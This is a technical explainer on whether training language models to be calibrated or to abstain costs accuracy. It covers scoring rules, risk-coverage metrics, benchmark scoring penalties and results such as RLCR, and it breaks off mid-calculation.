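# Does training language models to be calibrated cost them accuracy?

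## Confidence, abstention and three meanings of accuracy

Calibration-aware post-training methods train large language models to signal how reliable their answers are. Some train a model to attach a probability to each answer, so that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Others train it to reply "I don't know" to questions it would probably get wrong. Both respond to the fact that language models often state falsehoods as confidently as truths, which researchers call hallucination.

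Researchers disagree about whether training models to be calibrated makes them less accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward for accurate confidence left a model about as accurate as ordinary training did. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that rewards of the same type lowered accuracy, and traced the loss to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. The wider disagreement is partly about what happens to the models and partly about the word "accuracy", which can mean three different quantities once a model may decline to answer.

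### Post-training and the reward for a correct answer

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

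When a question has a known answer, as in mathematics, a program can score the response. *Tulu 3* (2024) named training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checking function replaces the reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Accuracy-only training is reinforcement learning with only this reward.

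The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

When a model's best guess has a one in ten chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. In a group of ten answers with one lucky correct guess, GRPO gives that guess a score of +3, the same score it would give a lone correct answer based on solid knowledge. An abstention in that group scores −0.33, the same as a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues' starting complaint about accuracy-only training is that the reward does not distinguish knowledge from luck, or caution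 from error.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare right-or-wrong grading to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a sensible student leaves no blanks. They show that under such grading an abstention is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, because any chance of a point is better than none. This applies to benchmarks as much as to training rewards, so a developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy is also, to some extent, picking the model that guesses most.

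### Where a confidence figure comes from

Verbalized confidence is a probability of being right that the model writes in its response. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) used outputs such as "61%" or "medium confidence". Reasoning models write a long passage of working before they answer, and usually state their confidence after the answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard format as separate blocks for the thinking, the answer and the number, in that order. A number written before the working can only estimate the chance that the model will solve the question, while one written afterwards can also reflect how that attempt went.

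The alternative is to compute confidence from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, the small units in which it generates text. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the simplest version, which multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean, which gives 0.88 for the same three tokens. Another variant, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

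A token probability measures how likely the model was to write a certain string, which can be very different from how likely the string is to be right. A model that might write either "NYC" or "New York City" splits its probability between two correct answers. Kim and Kang add that the same answer gets a different score depending on the text before it. In reasoning models, that text is the working, which has typically settled on an answer already, so the answer's tokens get probabilities close to 1 even when the working is wrong. Verbalized confidence avoids some of these problems. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that it also needs only one response and no access to the model's internals. Because the confidence number is part of the response, a reward can act on it directly.

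### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers.

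Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.5. It gets 45 of the 60 right (75%) and 18 of the 40 (45%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, where 0 is perfect.

ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Kim and Kang divide the confidence scale into ten bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) puts an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins, and the two methods can give different values for the same model. ECE can also improve without any change in confidence, as Ma and colleagues point out about reinforcement learning. If a model gives 95% confidence to every answer and its accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.30, though its confidence still doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

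The Brier score for an answer is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong answer scores 0.81. The average over the 100 answers above is 0.226.

What recommends the Brier score as a training signal is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

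p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term depends only on the true chance, and the second is zero exactly when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. With plain absolute error, the average penalty is not lowest when q equals p. For the same p, it is 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so a model trained on absolute error would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong. The logarithmic score is another proper rule.

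How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

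A model can have good calibration and poor ranking, or the reverse. For example, a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60 of 100 questions right has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence scores can't help a user identify the 40 wrong answers. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) explains that calibration is a property of scores over a whole population, so a model that always outputs the population average is calibrated by definition.

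Another model could also be right on 60 of 100 questions but assign 95% confidence to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, and answering only when confidence is above 90% would remove every error and keep every correct answer. Yet its ECE would be 0.37, mostly because it assigns 85% confidence to answers that are never right. Its Brier score would be 0.29, which is also worse than the 0.24 of the model that always gives 60%. Someone who has seen the pattern could easily fix this by relabelling 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong", but relabelling can't help the model that gives every answer the same confidence.

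A high AUROC does not necessarily show that a model can spot its own mistakes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a predictor that looks only at how hard a question is and ignores the answer. This predictor reaches perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. A good AUROC over a mix of easy and hard questions may therefore mean only that the model can tell easy questions from hard ones.

### Three accuracies on one hundred questions

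When a model can decline to answer, its accuracy depends on how skipped questions are counted. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Overall accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions, so an abstention counts the same as an error. Selective accuracy is correct answers divided by answered questions, and risk is one minus selective accuracy. Full-coverage accuracy is the accuracy the model would have if it had to answer every question.

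Papers use different names for these measures. *REIN* (2026) calls overall accuracy "effective accuracy" and notes that it equals selective accuracy times coverage. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, uses "reliable accuracy" for selective accuracy.

A hypothetical model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Further training then teaches it to decline 30 of them. It would have got 24 of those wrong and 6 right. It answers the other 70 as before, getting 54 right and 16 wrong. The table compares this outcome with two others that start from the same model.

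| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall accuracy | Selective accuracy | Full-coverage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Declines 30, mostly would-be errors | 54 | 16 | 30 | 54% | 77% | 60% |
| Declines 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 42% | 60% | 60% |
| Answers everything, but less ably | 54 | 46 | 0 | 54% | 54% | 54% |

In the second row, a single change lowers overall accuracy by 6 points, raises selective accuracy by 17 points and leaves full-coverage accuracy unchanged. A paper could truthfully report any of these results as the effect on accuracy. The second and fourth rows have the same overall accuracy, 54%, but of the two models, only the one in the fourth row has got worse at the task.

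Selective accuracy can also mislead. *REIN* warns that a model can raise it simply by refusing hard questions, and a model that answered only the ten easiest might score 100%. The count of wrong answers can mislead as well. In the third row, it falls from 40 to 28 even though the model chooses blindly which questions to refuse. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how each score counts abstentions. Overall accuracy counts them as wrong answers, while the hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by all questions) counts them as right ones. They propose reporting coverage and risk separately. Plotting risk against coverage at different confidence thresholds for answering gives a risk-coverage curve.

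Full-coverage accuracy is the closest of the three measures to a model's ability, but it takes extra work to measure when the model abstains. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a two-stage test that first lets the model answer or decline, then requires a best guess on every question it declined. The result is still an estimate, because a model trained to decline may respond oddly when a prompt forbids it, and a poor forced guess could reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. If a model never declines and only attaches a confidence score to each answer, all three accuracies are equal, so a fall in accuracy cannot come from abstention.

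### Three kinds of training

Confidence rewards score the model on its stated confidence and whether its answer was right, usually in addition to the reward for correctness. The best-known version adds a Brier-score term. Since these models normally answer every question, the issue is whether they end up less able than they would have been under accuracy-only training. The result can depend on the baseline. If a model starts at 50% accuracy and reaches 63% with accuracy-only training but 60% with a confidence reward, the confidence reward has raised accuracy by 10 points over the starting model but left it 3 points below accuracy-only training. The accuracy lost to calibration is the 3-point gap, and estimating it fairly requires the same starting model, data and amount of training in both runs.

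Abstention rewards usually score "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected reward only above some level of confidence. Overall accuracy will fall whenever the model declines questions it would have got right, unless it also gets better at answering. Studies still need to establish whether accuracy also falls when the model has to answer every question, and whether the trained model chooses which questions to decline better than a simple confidence threshold that declines the same number.

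Recalibration starts from a model that has already been through preference training, which rewards the responses people prefer. Damani and colleagues cite earlier findings that initially well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. Recalibration is further training meant to correct this overconfidence, and the question is whether the model keeps the accuracy and other improvements it gained from preference training.

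## How risk-coverage curves show what was gained and lost

Two of the hypothetical models above had the same overall accuracy, 54%, although one had learned to decline questions and the other had got worse at answering them. Making both answer every question would reveal the difference, but only at full coverage. Researchers in selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, compare such systems at every level of coverage. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trace the field's central idea, the reject option, to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition.

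### From a confidence score to a curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One produces an answer to every question. The other releases the answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise outputs "don't know". On a test of N questions, let g be 1 for each released answer and 0 for each withheld one, and let e be 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Then

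coverage = Σg / N

risk = Σ(e × g) / Σg

With a high threshold, the system releases only its most confident answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and it also tends to raise risk if the confidence scores carry any information. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the resulting risk-coverage curve to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

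At the right-hand end of the curve, where the system answers every question, risk equals one minus the model's accuracy. The rest of the curve also depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the expected error rate. If confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, risk stays at zero until coverage equals the model's accuracy, then rises because only wrong answers remain.

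A language model trained to say "I don't know" usually has no adjustable threshold, so it appears on this plot as one point rather than a curve. To compare it with another system at matched coverage, Zhang and colleagues adjust the other system's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compare their risks. In their example of an unmatched comparison, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has the higher overall accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither difference shows which model is better at choosing which questions to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% on which it was most confident.

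### Two models and an outside estimator

Suppose developers train two models from the same starting point. Model A, trained only for accuracy, gets 60 of 100 questions right, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. Model B, trained with a confidence reward, gets 57 right. It marks 50 of its answers as confident and gets 45 of those right, but only 12 of the other 50.

When both models answer every question, A is right on 60% and B on 57%. When each answers only half, B gives its 50 confident answers and is right on 90% of them. A can only choose which questions to answer at random, so it is still right on 60%. Above half coverage, B also has to give answers that are right only 24% of the time, and its risk at coverage c becomes 0.76 − 0.33/c. A's risk is 0.40 at every coverage. The curves cross at a coverage of about 92%, so B is better for a user who can leave a tenth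 of the questions unanswered, and A is better for one who needs nearly all of them answered.

A could also be paired with an external confidence estimator, a separate procedure that scores A's answers. The estimator might sample several answers to each question and measure how often they agree, or it might be a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Suppose it selects 50 of A's answers, and 46 of them are right. The other 50 then contain 14 right answers.

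| Share of questions answered | A, own confidence | B, own confidence | A, external estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% right | 90% right | 92% right |
| 75% | 60% right | 68% right | 71% right |
| 100% | 60% right | 57% right | 60% right |

With the estimator, A is more accurate than B at every coverage from half to full, even though none of A's answers has changed. B's training looks worthwhile if A has only its own confidence to rank answers, since B loses 3 points of accuracy but gains a useful ranking, but it has no benefit over A with the estimator to make up for that loss.

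Whether a confidence reward appears to help therefore depends on which confidence estimator a study allows the accuracy-trained model to use. That model's stated confidence is a weak baseline, because its training never rewarded it for stating confidence well. An external estimator is a harder baseline to beat, but it needs additional resources, such as extra samples, labelled examples or access to the model's internals, whereas the confidence-trained model gives its confidence with the answer. The confidence-trained model might also benefit from an external estimator, so the fairest comparison lets both models use the same estimators.

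The choice of confidence score can substantially change the error rate at a given coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two scores on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the highest probability the network assigned to any class, and the second measured how much the network's output varied when they randomly switched off some of its units. At 60% coverage, the first score gave an error rate of 10% and the second more than 20% with the same underlying classifier.

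### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who want to rank many systems usually reduce each curve to the area under it, known as AURC:

AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

Here r(c) is the risk at coverage c, so AURC is the average risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. In the example, AURC is 0.400 for A with its own confidence, 0.201 for B, and 0.178 for A with the external estimator.

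A model can lower its AURC by getting more questions right or by ranking its answers better, and AURC alone does not show which happened. Excess AURC was meant to isolate the ranking. It is the model's AURC minus the AURC that the same answers would have under a perfect ranking. For a model of accuracy a, the AURC under a perfect ranking is (1 − a) + a ln a. For B this is 0.110, so its excess AURC is 0.092.

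Even after the subtraction, excess AURC still partly depends on accuracy. For a model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, excess AURC is −a ln a, where a is accuracy. That is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, so the more accurate model appears to rank its answers far better even though both models rank them equally badly.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this fault to AURC, which gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Risk is the number of errors divided by the number of answers released, so each error adds more to the risk at low coverage, when few answers have been released. On a test of 100 questions, an error in the most confident answer adds 1 to the risk when the system has released one answer, 1/2 when it has released two, and so on down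 to 1/100 when it has released them all. The average over the curve is 0.052. An error in the fiftieth most confident answer adds an average of only 0.007, about a seventh as much.

As a result, a system can have a better AURC than another despite being worse in both accuracy and ranking. Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, largely because of a few confident errors. It made 446 errors, and four of them produced the first four peaks in its curve. Many of the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. In question answering, a few mistakes in the answer key could likewise raise a good model's AURC noticeably.

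Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk divides the number of released errors by all N questions instead of by the number released, so it is the chance that a question leads to an error the system fails to withhold. For right-or-wrong scoring, the area has a simple form:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term shrinks to zero as the ranking becomes perfect, and the second depends only on accuracy. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers the total. On the 100-question test, an error ranked first now counts only about twice as much as one ranked fiftieth.

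The three systems in the example have AUGRC scores of 0.200, 0.133 and 0.120, the same order as under AURC. In real comparisons, the two metrics can produce different rankings. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

Two risk-coverage curves can cross without either area showing it. B's AURC is half that of A using A's own confidence, but A is better for anyone who needs more than 92% of questions answered. AURC is also a poor training target if the aim is calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a recent reward built on AURC is not a proper scoring rule.

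### The price of a wrong answer

A curve lists the available trade-offs, and choosing a point on it requires a view of how bad a wrong answer is. The classic treatment is Chow's, in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections that Kalai and colleagues cite as a source for their own proposal. In their version, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

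p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same work, prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

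Applying the rule to the example gives the penalty above which B is the better model. A's confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so A should answer either everything or nothing. With a penalty of L points per wrong answer, A scores 60 − 40L by answering everything. B can answer only the half it is confident about and score 45 − 5L. The two scores are equal when L is about 0.43, which corresponds to a threshold of 30%. At lower penalties, A's extra right answers outweigh its extra wrong ones, and at higher penalties B scores more. At a penalty of 1, B scores 40 and A scores 20. With the external estimator, A beats B at any penalty low enough for B to score above zero.

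Chow's rule depends on the values of the confidence scores, whereas the risk-coverage curve depends only on the order they put the answers in. Any recalibration that preserves the order therefore leaves the curve unchanged. Suppose B attaches 99% to its confident answers and 70% to the rest, when the true figures are 90% and 24%. Its curve, AURC and AUROC are the same as with the true figures. But under a penalty of 1, applying Chow's rule to the stated figures would make B answer all 100 questions and score 14 points, instead of the 40 it would score by giving only its confident answers. Replacing the two stated figures with the true ones after training would correct this. If such a correction could produce the same gain in calibration as a training method, that gain is little reason to accept a loss of accuracy.

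Any single score over all questions gives abstention a value relative to right and wrong answers, even if nobody chose that value. The scheme above is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. When t = 0, the score is overall accuracy, and when t = 1, it is one minus the hallucination rate. Setting t to 0.5 ranks models the same way as the net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

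Most benchmarks penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses out of ten. Under its instructions, an unhelpful response gets 3 or 4 and a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention may score below a hallucination.

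Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. They ran the method with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For all four models, accuracy fell by between 3 and 13 points, while the net score rose. GPT-5 went from 49% right and 44% wrong to 42% right and 14% wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this change because right answers fell by 7 points, even though wrong answers fell by 30.

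The researchers' remedy is an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Under open rubrics, the method was also at least as accurate as the baseline, with gains of 1 or 2 points. But when the rubric forbade abstention, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers, so the second attempt may account for the gain.

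In the same experiment, all four models scored below zero without the method when the stated penalties were 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that leaving the rubric out has one advantage, because real users rarely specify how confident they want a model to be.

### Right, wrong and unanswered on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of the preprint, compares SimpleQA results for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The comparison shows how much a headline accuracy figure can leave out. Kalai and colleagues later ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, once with the plain question and once with an instruction to always answer.

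| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| OpenAI's figures | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| Later run, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Later run, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| Later run, told to answer | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
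| Later run, told to answer | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

In OpenAI's figures, the older model is 2 percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. If an "I don't know" earns more than about 4% of the credit for a right answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

The last two rows come close to full-coverage accuracy, and the order reverses in them. GPT-5-mini trailed by 4.6 points when it could abstain and led by 1.6 when it had to answer, so its apparent deficit came from abstaining. The questions it skipped were mostly ones it would have gotten wrong. Requiring it to answer another 62% or so of the test added only about 6 points of right answers. If its other answers stayed the same, it got roughly 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43% of those it answered when it could abstain.

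This comparison shows only that a model can score a few points lower than another in overall accuracy and still be more capable. It doesn't measure the effect of calibration training on accuracy, because the two models are different products and surely differ in more than their willingness to abstain.

A similar breakdown is possible for late 2026 with *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge across many professional fields run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that the test's main index adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered. It was right on about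 76% of the questions it answered. The questions differ from SimpleQA's, so these percentages do not measure progress since o4-mini.

The implicit penalty for wrong answers still changes the ranking of the top models. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54. With that index and an accuracy of at most about 66%, Carbon got at most about 12% of the questions wrong. The difference between successive versions of one model can be small. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

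### Ties, thresholds and small tests

Verbalized confidence often produces a coarse curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifiers produced finely graded scores, but a language model states its confidence in whole percentages at best, and may use only a few round values. Model B has two confidence levels, so a threshold can set its coverage only to 50% or 100%. The crossing at 92% exists only if B picks at random among its low-confidence answers. A model that states 95% for four fifths of its answers has no usable threshold below 80% coverage, however well calibrated it is. Papers that report AURC for such models should explain how they broke ties, because sorting tied answers by dataset position can give a different value from averaging over random orders.

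Choosing the threshold is a form of fitting, so if researchers try many thresholds on the test questions and keep the one with the lowest risk, some of its advantage will be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv split the CIFAR-10 validation images into two halves of about 5,000 each, chose the threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. When they asked for a risk of at most 2%, the system answered 84.7% of the held-out images and got 1.5% of those wrong. Setting a threshold only to match another system's coverage is safer because it requires counting answers, not grading them. In either case, an external estimator that learns from graded answers needs its own separate data.

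Geifman and El-Yaniv also calculated how high the true risk could plausibly be, given the errors they observed. If a system makes k errors in m released answers, the upper bound b is the solution of

Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

The bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ. Model B made 5 errors in its 50 confident answers, an observed risk of 10%. With δ set at 5%, the bound is about 20%, so these results are consistent with a true risk about twice the observed one. At half coverage, model A got 46 answers right and model B got 45, a difference far too small to be evidence that A's true risk is lower.

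The gap at full coverage is also uncertain when the test is small. For two models tested on separate sets of 100 questions, a 95% interval around a 3-point difference runs from about −11 to +17 points. Each set would need roughly 2,100 questions for the interval to exclude zero. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, because they tend to get many of the same ones right or wrong. Repeated training runs are also needed to separate the effect of the reward from chance variation in training. Risk estimates are even less certain at low coverage, since a 500-question test leaves only 50 answers at 10% coverage.

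## A Brier-score reward that reported no loss of accuracy

The best-known claim that training for calibration doesn't reduce accuracy comes from Damani and colleagues, who released their paper in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier-score penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer. They proved that the penalty doesn't change which answer is best, and in their main experiments accuracy stayed within about two points of the accuracy reached by accuracy-only training.

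### Why the best answer stays best

An RLCR model writes an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, they earn 0.19 and −0.01. A wrong answer earns at most 0 and a right answer at least 0, so a wrong answer never earns more than a right one, as Damani and colleagues note on their project page.

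That alone does not rule out a loss of accuracy. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and attaching zero confidence to it, and this might pay better than an honest attempt at a hard question. To check, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The correctness term is worth p on average, and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

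p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is p, the answer's chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any answer that might be right.

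The proof extends to any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough. The theorem does not hold for the logarithmic score, because its penalties are unbounded.

### From the optimum to a training run

The theorem describes only the response with the highest expected reward. It does not guarantee that training reaches that response, or that accuracy holds up along the way. The expected reward can also be written as q(2p − q), which is negative whenever the stated confidence q is more than twice the true chance p of being right. A model that assigns 90% confidence to an answer with a 30% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0. Keeping the answer and lowering the confidence to 30% would be better still, but training can reinforce that only if the model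 sometimes writes 30%.

Wang and colleagues make the same point about training of this type, which learns only from the confidence values the model already produces. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a case where those values barely moved. In that study, researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on trivia questions with an RLCR-style reward. Over the 437 steps of the longest run, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so the result shows only that calibration can fail to emerge.

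GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can also make models overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained with GRPO to forecast chance events became highly overconfident, while models trained with two other algorithms were well calibrated. The experiments traced the difference to that division. If an event happens nine times in ten and a model's forecasts are close to 0.9, nine outcomes each push the forecast up slightly and the tenth pushes it down hard. Under a proper scoring rule, these pushes balance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all ten about equally strong, so the forecast climbs towards certainty. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tests a version of GRPO without the division for a similar reason, and Damani and colleagues adopted that change.

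The formula suggests that the reward may also change how strongly training favours correct answers on different questions, though Damani and colleagues did not measure this. The expected reward is p², so raising the chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Accuracy-only training would add 0.10 in both cases. The incentive to be correct is therefore weaker on hard questions and stronger on easy ones. Standard GRPO would cancel much of this difference by dividing each question's rewards by their standard deviation, but the version without that division leaves it in place.

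Tan and colleagues provide a rough check. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the same reward, also without the division, and split accuracy by difficulty. On Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems, the model scored lower than one trained only for accuracy, by 0.1 points on easy questions, 0.7 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. On a multi-step reading task, it scored 0.4 points higher on easy questions and 0.7 lower on both medium and hard ones. On a third dataset, DeepMath, it scored between 1.4 and 2.1 points lower at every level. The first two results fit the inference, but gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

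### Accuracy after training

Damani and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, an earlier model in the same family as Qwen3. They trained two models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and two on Big-Math. For each dataset, they used the RLCR reward for one model and the accuracy-only reward for the other. Each model went through its training data once, with 32 responses sampled per question.

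They altered the 20,000 HotpotQA training questions to create uncertainty. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. They kept 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly, and left out problems that LLaMA-8B, a Meta model of similar size, solved more than 70% of the time.

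The two models in each pair differed in their prompts and outputs as well as their rewards. The RLCR model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty, as prompted, between its answer and its confidence figure. The accuracy-only model had a shorter prompt and wrote only its reasoning and answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | Accuracy-only | RLCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
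| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | +2.3 |
| Big-Math | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Big-Math | Five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% | −1.6 |

All of these models answered every question, so abstention can't explain the differences. On the tasks used for training, both rewards produced large gains over the base model, and RLCR's gain was nearly as large as the other reward's.

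RLCR's 2.3-point advantage on other datasets comes almost entirely from two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and GSM8K. Training on HotpotQA with the accuracy-only reward lowered the MATH-500 score from 46.8% to 38.6%, while the RLCR model scored 45.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy-only model scored 80.1% and the RLCR model 86.3%. RLCR seems to have preserved more mathematical ability during training on reading questions, though the different prompts may have contributed. On the other four datasets, the differences ranged from −1.4 to +2.0 points.

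Some benchmarks showed larger differences than the overall 1.6-point deficit after mathematics training. RLCR scored 2.7 points higher than accuracy-only training on TriviaQA but 6.7 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, it scored 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for accuracy-only training.

### What 1,000 questions can show

The HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions. At 63% accuracy, the standard error of one model's score is

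√(0.63 × 0.37 / 1000) ≈ 0.015

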